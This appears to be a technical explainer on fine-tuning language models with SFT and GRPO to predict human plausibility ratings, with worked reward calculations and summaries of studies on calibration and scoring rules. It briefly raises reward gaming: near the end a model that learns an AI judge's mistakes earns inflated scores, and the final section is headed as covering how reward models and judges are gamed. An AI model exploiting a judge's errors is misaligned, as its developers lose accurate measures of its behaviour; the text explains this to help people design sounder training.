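The main settings in SFT are the learning rate, which is the size of each adjustment, and the number of epochs, or passes through the training set. The RLHF Book gives a learning rate of 0.00001 for OLMo 2, a thirtieth of the rate in its original training, and 0.00005 to 0.00008 for Olmo 3. Park and colleagues chose a much lower rate of 0.0000005 and trained for two epochs. Teams commonly try several rates, save copies of the model called checkpoints, and keep the checkpoint that does best on held-out examples. Xue and colleagues add epochs one at a time and stop when the loss on held-out examples rises by more than 0.01.

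With ratings, a developer should not expect that loss to approach zero. Even a perfect model would have a loss of 1.47 on Mia's story, so the developer can compare the loss with the average entropy of the held-out rating distributions instead. This comparison is rough for small panels, because five raters often miss the rarer answers and make a story look less contested than it is.

Small panels are also the reason not to train for too long. In the first epoch or two, a model mostly learns patterns that hold across many stories. Later it begins to memorise individual panels. If nobody on the panel for Mia's story happened to give it a 5, the model would learn that nobody does. As it memorises, its training loss keeps falling while its loss on new stories starts to rise.

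The checkpoint that scores best after SFT is not always the best one to start RL from. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters with SFT and then RL, and tested them on seven mathematics benchmarks. In one set of runs with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the score after RL.

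Repeating the SFT data too many times limited what some models gained from RL. A 12-billion-parameter Mistral model's score kept rising through four epochs of SFT, but its score after RL stopped improving after two. For a small Qwen3 model, more SFT raised the score before RL but lowered it afterwards. Models trained on short, easy examples also learned quickly during SFT, then gained less from RL than models trained on examples of varied length. Some repetition was still useful. For the same amount of computing, two passes over half of a large dataset usually gave better results than one pass over all of it.

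Kang and colleagues found that loss on held-out examples and Pass@64 predicted the final result better than the ordinary score did. Pass@64 is the chance that at least one of 64 sampled answers is correct. For the Llama model, the rank correlation with the final result was 0.75 for the ordinary score, 0.94 for held-out loss and 0.95 for Pass@64. For the Mistral model, the figures were 0.78, 0.90 and 0.92. Held-out loss works only for comparing runs on the same data, because some datasets are harder to predict than others.

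All of this comes from mathematics, and Pass@64 is useless for a five-point scale because a model that picks numbers at random will almost always hit the majority label at least once in 64 tries. Held-out loss carries over much better because it directly measures how well the model predicts the ratings of new stories. A reasonable choice is the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss among those that reliably answer with a number. It also helps to sample eight replies to each of a few hundred stories and check how often they differ, because eight identical replies provide no training signal for RL.

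### One step of reinforcement learning

Most recent work of this kind uses an RL algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced it. For each prompt, the model samples a group of answers. A reward function scores them, and the algorithm compares each score with the group's average.

Suppose the model reads Mia's story and samples four answers: 1, 2, 3 and 5. One possible reward is 1 minus the distance from the raters' mean of 2.5, divided by 4, the length of the scale. The answer 5 lies 2.5 points from the mean, so it earns 1 − 2.5/4, or 0.375. Another possible reward is 1 for the majority label and 0 for everything else. To get each answer's advantage, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

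advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

For the distance reward, the group mean is 0.6875 and the standard deviation is 0.207. For the majority reward, they are 0.25 and 0.433.

| Sampled answer | Reward for closeness to the mean | Advantage | Reward for the majority label | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.625 | −0.30 | 1 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 0.875 | 0.90 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.90 | 0 | −0.58 |
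| 5 | 0.375 | −1.51 | 0 | −0.58 |

Training then raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Four of the ten raters gave the answer 1. Rewarding closeness to the mean makes this answer less likely, while rewarding a match with the majority label makes it much more likely. Both rewards give 2 and 3 the same score, though twice as many raters chose 2.

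The size of the probability changes depends on the learning rate. Suppose the model starts with 20% on each of the five answers, and one step moves the internal score behind each sampled answer by a tenth of that answer's advantage. Under the distance reward, answers 2 and 3 each rise to 21.8%, answer 1 falls to 19.3% and answer 5 falls to 17.1%. Answer 4, which was not sampled, barely changes, ending at 19.9%. A real model uses the same parameters for every story, so the step also shifts its answers to other stories about phones, stairs and falls.

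When a reply contains reasoning, every token in it gets the same advantage, including those in sensible sentences that precede a bad rating. The correction per token can also depend on the reply's length. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains a model for mathematics with software tools, uses a version of the algorithm that averages over the tokens of each reply, so a bad reply of 100 tokens receives a tenth as much correction per token as a bad reply of 10 tokens. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which trains models on mathematics before other subjects, divides by the number of tokens in the whole group, so every token counts equally.

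### Clipping

Sampling answers takes a lot of compute, so developers often take several training steps on the same batch. After the first step, the answers come from a slightly outdated model, and further large changes become risky. GRPO therefore tracks the ratio between an answer's current probability and its probability when the model sampled it. It uses clipping to stop rewarding changes that take this ratio outside a set range, such as 0.8 to 1.2.

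In the example, the answer 2 started at 20% and has a positive advantage, so this batch pushes it up until it passes 24%. The answer 5 has a negative advantage, so the batch pushes it down until it falls below 16%. Clipping works only in these two directions. If the answer 5 had risen to 25%, the batch would still push it down at full strength. When a reply has several tokens, the algorithm usually makes this comparison for each one.

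Clipping limits how much the model changes on each batch, but not how much it changes over many batches. Each new batch starts from the current model, so an answer whose probability grows by a fifth per batch goes from 20% to about 50% in five batches. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that one to four steps per batch is common. With a single step, clipping has no effect because the ratio is exactly 1 when the step begins.

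A fixed range of ratios also limits how much the probability of a rare answer can rise. An answer with a probability of 40% can reach 48% before clipping stops it, while one at 2% can reach only 2.4%. *AgentMath* raises the upper limit to help improbable tokens that matter for reasoning.

### Groups that teach nothing

If every answer in a group earns the same reward, each reward equals the average and the standard deviation is zero, so the advantage formula divides zero by zero. *AgentMath* adds a small constant to the standard deviation, which makes every advantage zero, but the group still doesn't contribute to training.

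Groups in which every answer gets the same reward can waste much of the compute. Under the majority reward, a model that gives Mia's story a 1 only 20% of the time will produce no 1 in 41% of groups of four and 17% of groups of eight. The distance reward scores a near miss higher than a bad one, so groups tie mostly when all the answers are the same. A model that puts 90% on one answer will give that answer eight times in a row 43% of the time. Heavy SFT produces this kind of confidence, which is probably part of why overtrained models gain less from RL.

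Developers disagree about which prompts to drop. *Reasoning Curriculum* keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer. Park et al. sample eight answers to each question before RL and remove the questions on which all eight pass. They keep those on which all eight fail, in case the model begins to solve them later. He et al. instead keep questions that the model always gets right, because it may still make mistakes on them during RL, and remove those it always gets wrong, because in their experience these rarely produce a reward later. A stronger model then diagnoses the errors, and the corrected reasoning goes into another round of SFT.

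He and colleagues' choice makes more sense for very small models, which have more questions that they will never solve by luck. For ratings under the majority reward, failing every attempt at a story often means only that the model disagrees with the largest group of raters, so the story's full distribution of ratings should be checked before the story is dropped.

Groups with nearly equal rewards cause a different problem. Suppose the raters' mean for Mia's story were 2.4 and the model sampled 2, 2, 2 and 3. The rewards would be 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.85. The difference is small, but so is the standard deviation, and dividing by it gives the 3 an advantage of −1.73, the same as an outright failure among three successes would get. If the mean were 2.6, the 3 would get +1.73 instead. With ten raters the standard error of the mean is about 0.5, so chance alone can determine the direction of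 a full-strength update.

A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation, which would make the advantage of the 3 a harmless −0.04. Lambert points out that leaving it out gives less weight to rare successes on the hardest mathematics problems, where one answer in many is right and the group therefore has little variation. This is less of a problem for ratings, since a 3 among 2s is seldom a breakthrough, so leaving out the division looks like the better choice for the distance reward.

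### How PPO differs

Most early work on RL from human feedback used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the source of GRPO's clipping. The two methods differ in what they compare each reward with. PPO trains an additional model, the value model, to predict the current reply's reward, with the prediction updated at every token. If the value model predicts 0.70 for Mia's story and the reply "2" receives 0.875, the advantage is about 0.175. PPO can calculate this from one reply, whereas GRPO has no value model and needs the other replies in the group to supply an average.

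The value model is usually as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), its predictions can also be inaccurate for long replies, which makes training unstable. But the value model lets PPO give different tokens different credit. If a good explanation goes wrong halfway, the value model's prediction should drop at that point, so the earlier tokens are not penalized for the mistake.

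PPO loses this benefit when the reply is a single number, because only one token matters. Sampling eight such replies also takes very little compute. GRPO is the natural choice for bare ratings, and PPO is worth the extra resources only if the replies contain long reasoning and the value model is accurate.

### What the KL penalty allows

Nothing so far stops RL from carrying the model a long way from where SFT left it. The reward is only a stand-in for what the developer wants, as the RLHF Book stresses, so developers often add a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model. The penalty is the KL divergence between the two models' probabilities, multiplied by a strength β. Training then tries to maximise

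average reward − β × KL divergence from the reference model

For a single story with five possible answers, the best policy has an exact formula. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another must bring no gain. That is the case when reward − β ln(π/π_ref) has the same value for every answer, where π is the trained model's probability and π_ref is the reference model's. Solving for π gives

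π(answer) = π_ref(answer) × exp(reward/β) / *Z*

where *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 100%. Each answer keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

Suppose the reference model gives the most common label a probability of 20%, and that label earns a reward of 1 while all other answers earn 0. With β at 0.5, the label's weight is multiplied by e², or about 7.4, which raises it from 0.2 to 1.48. The other answers keep a combined weight of 0.8, so the label's new probability is 1.48/2.28, or 65%. With β at 0.1, the factor is about 22,000 and the probability rises above 99.9%, even though only 40% of the raters chose that label.

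A β of about 1.02 would bring the label's probability to 40%, but that value works only for this story and this starting point. If SFT had already taught the model the correct 40%, a β of 0.5 would raise it to 83%, and no finite β would keep it at 40%. The distance reward also distorts a model that starts out matching the raters' shares. With β at 0.1, the probability of answer 1 falls from 40% to about 10% and that of answer 5 from 20% to less than 1%, while that of answer 2 rises from 20% to 58%. A penalty can slow this loss of disagreement, but preventing it requires a reward that is highest when the model's probabilities match the raters' shares.

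GRPO moves the model further toward the majority label than the formula predicts, because dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards strengthens the reward relative to the penalty. With groups of four, a β of 0.5 and a starting probability of 20% for the majority label, the reward and penalty balance when that label's probability is about 88%, rather than the 65% the formula predicts.

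Many projects now omit the penalty. *AgentMath* and *Reasoning Curriculum* both do so to encourage exploration, and Lambert observes that this has become common where a program can check the answers. There is much more reason to keep the penalty for ratings on which people disagree, because certainty is itself an error there, whereas certainty about a correct solution in mathematics does little harm.

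Park and colleagues kept the penalty at a low β of 0.02. Their reward gave up to 1 point for the required format and 2 for an answer that the judge accepted. According to the formula, training at that β would eventually make the model practically certain of whatever the judge preferred, but a short run stops well before that point. Their run made four passes over at most 3,000 questions in batches of 128, which is fewer than 100 steps, and took about two and a half hours on five Nvidia H200 processors. The small number of steps probably restrained the model more than the penalty did.

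The last decision is which RL checkpoint to keep. Park and colleagues saved one after every step and chose the one with the most correct answers on a fresh set of machine-written questions, scored by the same judge that had supplied the reward. Fresh questions avoid favouring a model that has memorised its training questions, but a model that has learned the judge's mistakes would still get an inflated score. A project with human ratings can avoid this by using held-out ratings to choose the checkpoint. It should compare the model's probabilities with the raters', because a model whose top answers are all correct may no longer give any probability to minority views.

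## Rewards computed directly from human ratings

A developer who has stored the ten ratings of Mia's story can compute a reward from them with a formula, without training a reward model. The choice of formula matters because RL, run for long enough, moves the model towards whichever response earns the highest average reward. Three natural formulas lead the model to three different answers to the same story, and none of those answers reproduces the raters' full distribution.

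### Mode, median or mean

The simplest formula picks one of the ten raters at random and gives a reward of 1 if the model's answer matches that rater's, and 0 otherwise. The other two formulas subtract a penalty when the model's answer differs from the random rater's. One uses the distance between the two answers, and the other uses the square of that distance. The table shows the average reward for each answer to Mia's story.

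| Model's answer | Chance of matching | Average distance | Average squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 1.5 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 20% | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 10% | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 10% | 1.9 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 20% | 2.5 | 8.7 |

An answer of 1, the mode, is most likely to match a random rater, while an answer of 2, the median, has the smallest average distance from the ratings. Moving from 1 to 2 brings the answer one step closer to six raters and one step further from four, but moving from 2 to 3 brings it closer to only four and further from six.

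With squared distance, the best answer is the mean rating, which is 2.5 here. For any answer *a*, the average squared distance from the ratings equals (*a* − mean)² plus the variance of the ratings, which the model can't change. At 2.5, the average squared distance is 2.45. If the model may only give whole numbers, 2 and 3 tie.

A developer can average the reward over all ten raters instead of drawing one at random, which gives the same target with less noise. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that randomly flipped yes/no rewards weaken the training signal and leave the model with a lower final success rate. In their analysis, the average gap in reward between a right and a wrong answer shrinks from 1 to 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. If 60% of people find a story plausible and one random rater decides the reward, the majority answer fails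 40% of the time and the minority answer passes 40% of the time, so only a fifth of the gap is left.

Their remedy is to estimate the error rates and correct the reward for them, which suits a faulty answer checker. But a rater in the minority has not made an error, and correcting for that rater would only move the model to the majority label faster.

### Why these rewards cannot preserve disagreement

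Suppose the policy gives the five answers probabilities π₁ to π₅, and the answers earn average rewards *R*₁ to *R*₅. The policy's average reward is

π₁*R*₁ + π₂*R*₂ + π₃*R*₃ + π₄*R*₄ + π₅*R*₅

This is a weighted average, so it can't exceed the largest *R*, and it equals the largest *R* only if all the probability is on answers that earn it. *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (Mohri, Schneider and Wu, 2026) also describes ordinary RL as having an objective that is linear in the distribution of answers. A different formula for *R* can change which answer has the largest *R*, but maximizing the average still puts all the probability on that one answer unless there is a tie.

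The raters' split of 40%, 20%, 10%, 10% and 20% would be optimal only if all five answers earned the same reward. Every other policy would then be just as good, including one that always answers 4.

The developer can avoid this problem by having the model state a probability for each rating in its reply, then scoring the full set of probabilities. Alternatively, the developer can score several sampled replies together.

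### What happens when the majority label sets the reward

Asking for probabilities doesn't help if the reward depends on only one of them. Suppose the model replies to Mia's story with five percentages, and the reward is *q*, the probability it stated for the majority label. The raters' shares determine only which label that is, so the reward is highest at *q* = 100% whether the raters split 51 to 49 or all agreed.

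If GRPO samples four replies with *q* at 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%, their average reward is 0.65. Training makes the two above this average more likely, which raises the average for the next group, and this continues until *q* reaches 100%.

The same is true if the model replies with a single rating and earns 1 for the majority label. Its average reward is then π, the probability it gives that label. A language model computes its probabilities from internal scores, and the slope of π with respect to the label's score is π(1 − π). This slope is positive for any π between 0 and 1, so the expected update keeps raising π toward 1, where the update becomes zero. A KL penalty can only stop the rise earlier.

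### Scoring stated probabilities

A proper scoring rule is a score whose expected value is highest when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. The two best-known are the Brier score and the logarithmic score.

For a statement *q*₁ to *q*₅ and one rater's answer, the Brier reward is

−Σ (*q*ₖ − *o*ₖ)²

where *o*ₖ is 1 for the answer that the rater gave and 0 for the other four. Averaged over all raters, it becomes

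−Σ (*q*ₖ − *p*ₖ)² − (1 − Σ *p*ₖ²)

where *p*ₖ is the share of raters who gave each answer. The second part is fixed, at 0.74 for Mia's story. The first part is zero when the stated probabilities equal the raters' shares and negative otherwise. A perfect statement therefore earns −0.74. Stating 20% for every answer earns −0.80, and stating 100% for the majority label earns −1.20, so a model that is certain does worse than one that knows nothing.

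The logarithmic reward is the logarithm of the probability the model states for the rater's answer. Its average over the ten ratings is the negative of the SFT loss on them, so RL with this reward has the same target as SFT on all ten. The advantage of RL is that the model can reason in writing before stating a whole distribution, without needing a demonstration of the reasoning.

The two rules differ in which mistakes they penalise most. Suppose 10% of people answer yes to a yes/no question, but the model states 1%. Under the yes/no form of the Brier score, where the reward is minus the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, this mistake lowers the average reward by 0.0081, exactly as much as stating 59% when the true share is 50%. Under the logarithmic score, the first mistake lowers the average reward about nine times as much as the second. The logarithmic score is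 therefore better at training the model to account for small minorities, but it falls to minus infinity if the model states 0% for an answer that some rater gave, so developers have to set a minimum probability.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, compared five proper scoring rules as rewards. They trained GPT-OSS-120B to forecast yes/no news events on 7,076 questions and tested it on 965. Their main measure of honesty was the expected calibration error, which groups forecasts by stated probability and averages the gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. Before this training, the model's error was 0.110. Training with the logarithmic score lowered it to 0.043, and training with the Brier score lowered it to 0.057. A rule that puts most of its weight on forecasts near 50% lowered it only to 0.095.

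The logarithmic and Brier models were almost equally accurate, with average squared errors of 0.1653 and 0.1648. The main comparison had one run per rule, so these small differences are weak evidence that one rule is better than another. The fifth rule's poor result is more informative, because that rule has the same theoretical optimum as the others. Although a proper rule guarantees that the optimum is correct, a short training run may not reach it.

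The Brier and logarithmic scores ignore the order of the ratings. If a rater gives a 2, they penalise probability on a 3 as much as probability on a 5. The ranked probability score is also proper, but it accounts for order by comparing predicted and actual cumulative shares, such as the share of raters at 2 or below. This makes it a natural choice for a five-point plausibility scale.

### SHALA-LLM: matching 100 raters

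Wu and colleagues compared a reward that targets the majority label with one that targets the full distribution of raters' labels. Their method, SHALA-LLM, uses GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which can process text, sound and images. The main experiment used only text, from the 3,113 sentence pairs of ChaosNLI, each labelled by 100 raters. The model had to state a probability for each of the three labels (follows, contradicts or neither).

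The majority-label reward was the probability the model stated for the raters' most common label. The distribution-matching reward was 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's stated probabilities and the shares of raters who chose each label. This distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. A third version multiplied the distribution-matching reward by a weight that grows with the raters' disagreement. Each reward had a single training run, with four sampled replies per prompt and no KL penalty.

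| Training reward | Accuracy on the majority label | Distance from the raters' distribution |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.603 | 0.375 |
| Probability on the majority label | 0.699 | 0.477 |
| Distribution matching | 0.736 | 0.192 |
| Distribution matching, with extra weight on contested items | 0.768 | 0.181 |

Training with the majority-label reward made the model better at picking the most common label but worse at matching everything else about the distribution, as expected from the proof above. The decline was concentrated on contested items. On another measure of overlap, where 1 is a perfect match, the majority-trained model scored 0.970 when raters mostly agreed and 0.693 when they disagreed most, compared with 0.844 for the untrained model on the most contested items.

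Distribution matching also gave higher accuracy than the reward that targeted the majority label directly. One likely reason is that when four replies all state 0% for the right label, they get the same majority-label reward, so the model learns nothing from them. Their distances from the raters' distribution can still differ, which lets the model learn from the better ones. The gain was largest for contradictions, the rarest label. The model trained on the majority label recognised 33% of them, and the model trained with the full SHALA-LLM reward recognised 72%.

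Wu and colleagues also trained on judgements of emotion in Reddit comments and in podcast clips with sound. The untrained model was so far from the raters on these judgements that even the majority-label reward reduced the distance, from 0.681 to 0.542 on the comments and from 0.640 to 0.580 on the clips. Distribution matching reduced it more, to 0.449 and 0.550.

Individual predictions can still be poor when the distance is smaller. In one ChaosNLI item, 45% of raters thought the second sentence followed, 38% saw a contradiction and 17% chose "neither". The untrained model assigned all the probability to a contradiction. The trained model wrote that there were several valid readings, then gave 50% to "neither", the least popular answer.

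### The extra weight that mostly cancels

The weight on contested items is the entropy of the raters' answers divided by the maximum possible entropy. Mia's story would get a weight of 0.91. A story that nine raters scored 1 and one scored 2 would get 0.20, so Mia's story seems to count four and a half times as much.

But every reply to a given story has the same weight. Multiplying all the rewards in a group by 0.91 or 0.20 multiplies their standard deviation by the same number. GRPO divides by that standard deviation, so the weight cancels out of the advantage, apart from the effect of the small constant that keeps the divisor above zero. If four replies earn 0.80, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.65 before weighting and the constant is 0.0001, the advantages under the two weights differ by less than 1%.

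This depends on the division being switched on, which it almost certainly was. Wu and colleagues include it in their formula for the advantage. They trained with TRL, Hugging Face's open-source library, and kept its defaults for every setting they did not list. According to the library's manual page, *GRPO Trainer*, TRL divides by the standard deviation within each group by default. An older version of the *TRL documentation* also describes the division as something developers have to turn off.

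The weighting's one remaining effect is to remove unanimous items from training, because their weight is exactly zero and so all their rewards are zero. With 100 raters per item, few items are unanimous, so the improvement from 0.192 to 0.181 may be little more than chance variation in a single run. On the Reddit comments, the weighted version did slightly worse, at 0.465 against 0.449. Accuracy rose from 0.736 to 0.768, but the test set has only about 620 items, which gives each figure a standard error of about 0.017. A developer who wants contested stories to count for more can switch off the division or include those stories more often.

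### Distance rewards and small panels

The Jensen–Shannon reward worked with 100 raters per item, but it is not a proper scoring rule, which becomes a problem with five. Suppose 10% of people would answer yes to a question. In 59% of five-person panels, nobody will answer yes. Across all possible panels, a model that predicts the true 10% earns an average reward of 0.80, and one that predicts 0% earns 0.85, so training would teach the model to predict 0%.

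The Brier score avoids this flaw because it compares the prediction with each rating separately instead of measuring the distance to the panel's shares. Its average over many small panels is therefore still highest at 10%. This makes a proper scoring rule the safer reward for datasets like AmbiStory, where most items have only a few ratings.

### How GRPO produces overconfidence

Even a proper scoring rule can fail when GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 70% of people find a story plausible, and the developer uses the yes/no Brier score to score each group of replies against one random rater. In a group of four, three replies state 70% and one states 90%.

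If the rater finds the story plausible, the 90% reply gets a reward of −0.01 and the others each get −0.09. If not, the 90% reply gets −0.81 and the others each get −0.49. The 90% reply has a lower average reward than the others, −0.25 against −0.21. Without the division, its average advantage is −0.03, so training correctly makes it less likely.

With the division, the 90% reply gets an advantage of +1.73 when it wins and −1.73 when it loses, whatever the margin. It wins 70% of the time, so its average advantage is +0.69, and training makes the model more likely to give it. Once the model mostly states 90%, training favours a reply of 95% in the same way, and the forecasts drift towards certainty.

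Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found this drift in practice, using the logarithmic score. In a simulation with 20 kinds of yes/no question, standard GRPO pushed predictions to the lowest available probability whenever the true rate was below 50% and to the highest whenever it was above. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether reducing a particular gene's activity would strongly affect a cell, using outcomes from real experiments. As a remedy, they tested dropping the division and changing nothing else.

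| Method | Calibration error, simulation | Calibration error, gene experiments | Accuracy, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.67 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.68 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.67 |

A developer could easily miss the problem by looking only at the accuracy column. Accuracy depends only on which side of 50% a forecast falls, so an overconfident model looks as good as a calibrated one. Bereket and Leskovec also tried clipping with strict and loose limits, but it made almost no difference to calibration.

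*AlphaBet* (2026), which trains forecasting agents, states that dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards leaves the target of a proper score unchanged only if that standard deviation is the same for every possible outcome. *AlphaBet* therefore omits the division, as Turtel and colleagues do.

If a project has many ratings per story, a second remedy is to average each reply's score over all the raters before comparing replies. The 90% reply then always scores −0.25 against −0.21, so it loses with or without the division. SHALA-LLM's reward compared each reply with all 100 raters at once, which probably explains why it came close to the raters' distributions even though its training kept the division. With five raters, the average still depends partly on chance, so it is better to drop the division as well.

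### One answer with a stated confidence

Some applications need a single answer and an honest estimate of how likely it is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give both. If the answer is correct, *c* is 1, and otherwise it is 0. With a stated confidence *q*, the reward is

*c* − (*q* − *c*)²

Damani and colleagues prove that the model gets the highest average reward by giving the answer most likely to be correct. For an answer with a probability *p* of being correct, the best confidence to state is *p*. The average penalty is then *p*(1 − *p*), and the average reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), or *p*², which grows with *p*. An answer that is certainly wrong, given with a confidence of 0%, has no penalty but also earns no reward.

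If "correct" means agreeing with a randomly chosen rater, the best reply to Mia's story is "1, with 40% confidence", which earns 0.16, while "2, with 20% confidence" earns 0.04. The reward therefore teaches the model to give the most common rating and accurately state the share of raters who chose it, but not to report how the other 60% voted.

The logarithmic score can't replace the Brier score here. With it, the best reply containing a 1 would earn an average of 0.4 − 0.67, or −0.27. The model could do better by replying "7, with 0% confidence", which would earn 0 because no rater can give a 7. Damani and colleagues show that the proof works for bounded proper scores, but the logarithmic score has no lower bound. This problem doesn't arise when the model states a full distribution, because it then gives no separate answer that it could get wrong on purpose.

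For the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs to make the answers less certain. Ordinary RL for correctness gave an accuracy of 63.0% and a calibration error of 0.37, while the combined reward gave 62.1% and 0.03. Telling the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced its calibration error only to 0.34.

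The benefit shrank on unfamiliar material. The average calibration error on six other datasets, including CommonsenseQA, was 0.21. This was better than the base model's 0.40 and ordinary RL's 0.46, but still large. The trained model also sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers. All these questions have one official answer, so the confidence expresses the model's own uncertainty. The experiment doesn't address whether the same training teaches a model how far people disagree.

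### Scoring several answers together

If a developer wants a model that replies with one rating at a time but varies its replies as people do, the reward has to depend on the whole group of sampled replies. In one such formula, each reply's reward is twice the share of raters who gave that answer, minus the fraction of the other replies in the group that are identical to it. Averaged over the group, this reward is highest when the model gives each answer as often as the raters did.

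Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that GRPO doesn't reach this optimum. In a group of two, for example, if both replies to Mia's story are 1, they earn the same reward and neither has an advantage. If one is 1 and the other is 2, neither is penalised for repetition, so they earn 0.8 and 0.4 and the 1 has the advantage. Because a reply of 1 never earns less than the other reply, training raises its probability to 100%.

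Larger groups help, but not enough. Gao and colleagues derive where training settles when GRPO leaves out the standard deviation. With groups of eight, the model's answers for Mia's story would settle at 64% for 1, 18% each for 2 and 5, and 0% for 3 and 4. Even with an unlimited group size, the answer 1 would still get 60%.

GRPO goes wrong because it compares each reply with the rest of its group. When a reply repeats another, it also lowers the other's reward, so subtracting the group's average makes the repeating reply score better relative to the group. Gao and colleagues' corrected method, Team-GRPO, credits each reply with the change it makes to the whole group's reward. For groups of more than two, a developer can get the same effect in this case by multiplying the repetition penalty by 2(*K* − 1)/(*K* − 2), where *K* is the group size, which gives a factor of 3 for groups of four.

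On GlobalOpinionQA, a set of survey questions with the distribution of human answers, an untrained 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model had a squared error of 0.20. Training with two samples per question raised the error to 0.49 under GRPO, because the model collapsed onto the majority answer, and lowered it to 0.08 under Team-GRPO. For plausibility ratings, it is simpler to have the model state a distribution, because a single reply then contains the whole distribution. Group rewards are more useful when the model has to behave like a varied population, for example when it writes different endings to a story.

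### Partial credit when several answers are plausible

Some plausibility questions have more than one right answer. In *Physical Plausibility Reasoning via HCM-GRPO*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models to choose all the physically plausible images from four computer-generated pictures of a medicine package. The reward is the fraction of the correct options that the model chooses, or zero if it chooses any wrong option.

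This reward makes the model cautious. Suppose option A is certainly correct, option B is correct with probability *p*, and the other two are certainly wrong.

- **Choosing A alone** earns ½ if B is also correct and 1 if it isn't. The average is *p*/2 + (1 − *p*), or 1 − *p*/2.
- **Choosing A and B** earns 1 if B is correct and 0 if it isn't. The average is *p*.

Adding B increases the expected reward only if *p* > 1 − *p*/2, or *p* > 2/3. If the reward were 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, the expected reward would be 1 − *p* for choosing A alone and *p* for choosing both, so the threshold would be 1/2. With partial credit, the threshold rises as more options are certain, to 3/4 with two and 4/5 with three.

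Hu and colleagues had a good reason to prefer caution. An online shop displays only one of the pictures, so leaving out a good one does little harm, while including a bad one could be embarrassing. Their main test measure favours caution even more strongly because it counts any correct subset as a success, so adding an uncertain option can never help.

The same caution would distort a general record of what people find plausible. If a story has one obvious outcome and another with a 60% chance of being on the official list, a model trained with exact match would learn to include the second outcome, while one trained with partial credit would learn to omit it. A developer who wants to know how plausible each outcome is can ask the model for a probability for every option and apply the Brier score to each, which removes the threshold.

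### Choosing a reward

The table lists the optimum of each reward without a KL penalty. The entries for proper scores are for GRPO without division by the standard deviation.

| Reward | Optimum | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| Match with a random rater or the majority label | Always 1 for Mia's story | Items on which nearly everyone agrees |
| Minus the distance from each rater | 2 for Mia's story | A typical rating that a few extreme raters can't shift much |
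| Minus the squared distance from each rater | 2.5 for Mia's story, or 2 and 3 equally if only whole numbers count | Predicting average ratings |
| Stated probability of the majority label | 100% on 1 for Mia's story | Picking a label, when nobody will use the probabilities |
| Brier, logarithmic or ranked probability score on a stated distribution | 40%, 20%, 10%, 10% and 20% for Mia's story | Contested items, including those with few raters |
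| 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance | The panel's own shares | Contested items with about 100 raters each |
| Correctness plus a Brier score for confidence | "1, with 40% confidence" for Mia's story | One answer with an honest warning |
| Group reward with Team-GRPO | Sampled answers in the raters' proportions | Imitating a varied population |
| Partial credit, zero if any option is wrong | Add a second option only above a probability of 2/3 | Choosing several options when a wrong one is costly |

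## Learned reward models, AI judges and how they are gamed

The formulas above work because the model answers with numbers and people have already rated the story. If the model instead writes what happened to Mia's phone, it may produce an ending that nobody has rated, such as "The screen cracked, but she could still answer calls." A short run of 100 steps, with 128 stories per step and eight replies to each, produces about 100,000 endings. People cannot rate them all, so something has to predict how they would rate the rest.

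### Scores learned from comparisons

The traditional reward model is a language model that reads a prompt and a reply and outputs a single score, *r*. Developers train it on pairs of replies from which a rater has picked the better one. The Bradley–Terry formula, which Feng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, describe as the most common choice, turns two scores into a probability:

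P(rater prefers A to B) = exp(*r*_A) / (exp(*r*_A) + exp(*r*_B))

Suppose the ending with the cracked screen scores 1.5, and one where the phone bounces back up the stairs scores 0.5. The exponentials are 4.48 and 1.65, so the model predicts that a rater will prefer the cracked screen 73% of the time. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. It is 0.31 if the rater picked the cracked screen and 1.31 if they picked the bounce.

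The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both leaves it at 73%. Like the comparisons used to train the reward model, the scores show only how endings compare with each other. That is enough for GRPO, but a developer who needs ratings on the five-point scale can train the reward model to predict average ratings instead.

Bradley–Terry models take little compute to run. They can also represent disagreement if the developer keeps every vote. If three of five raters prefer A, the loss on the five votes is lowest at a predicted probability of 60%, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.41. If the developer keeps only the majority's choice, the loss continues to fall as the score difference grows.

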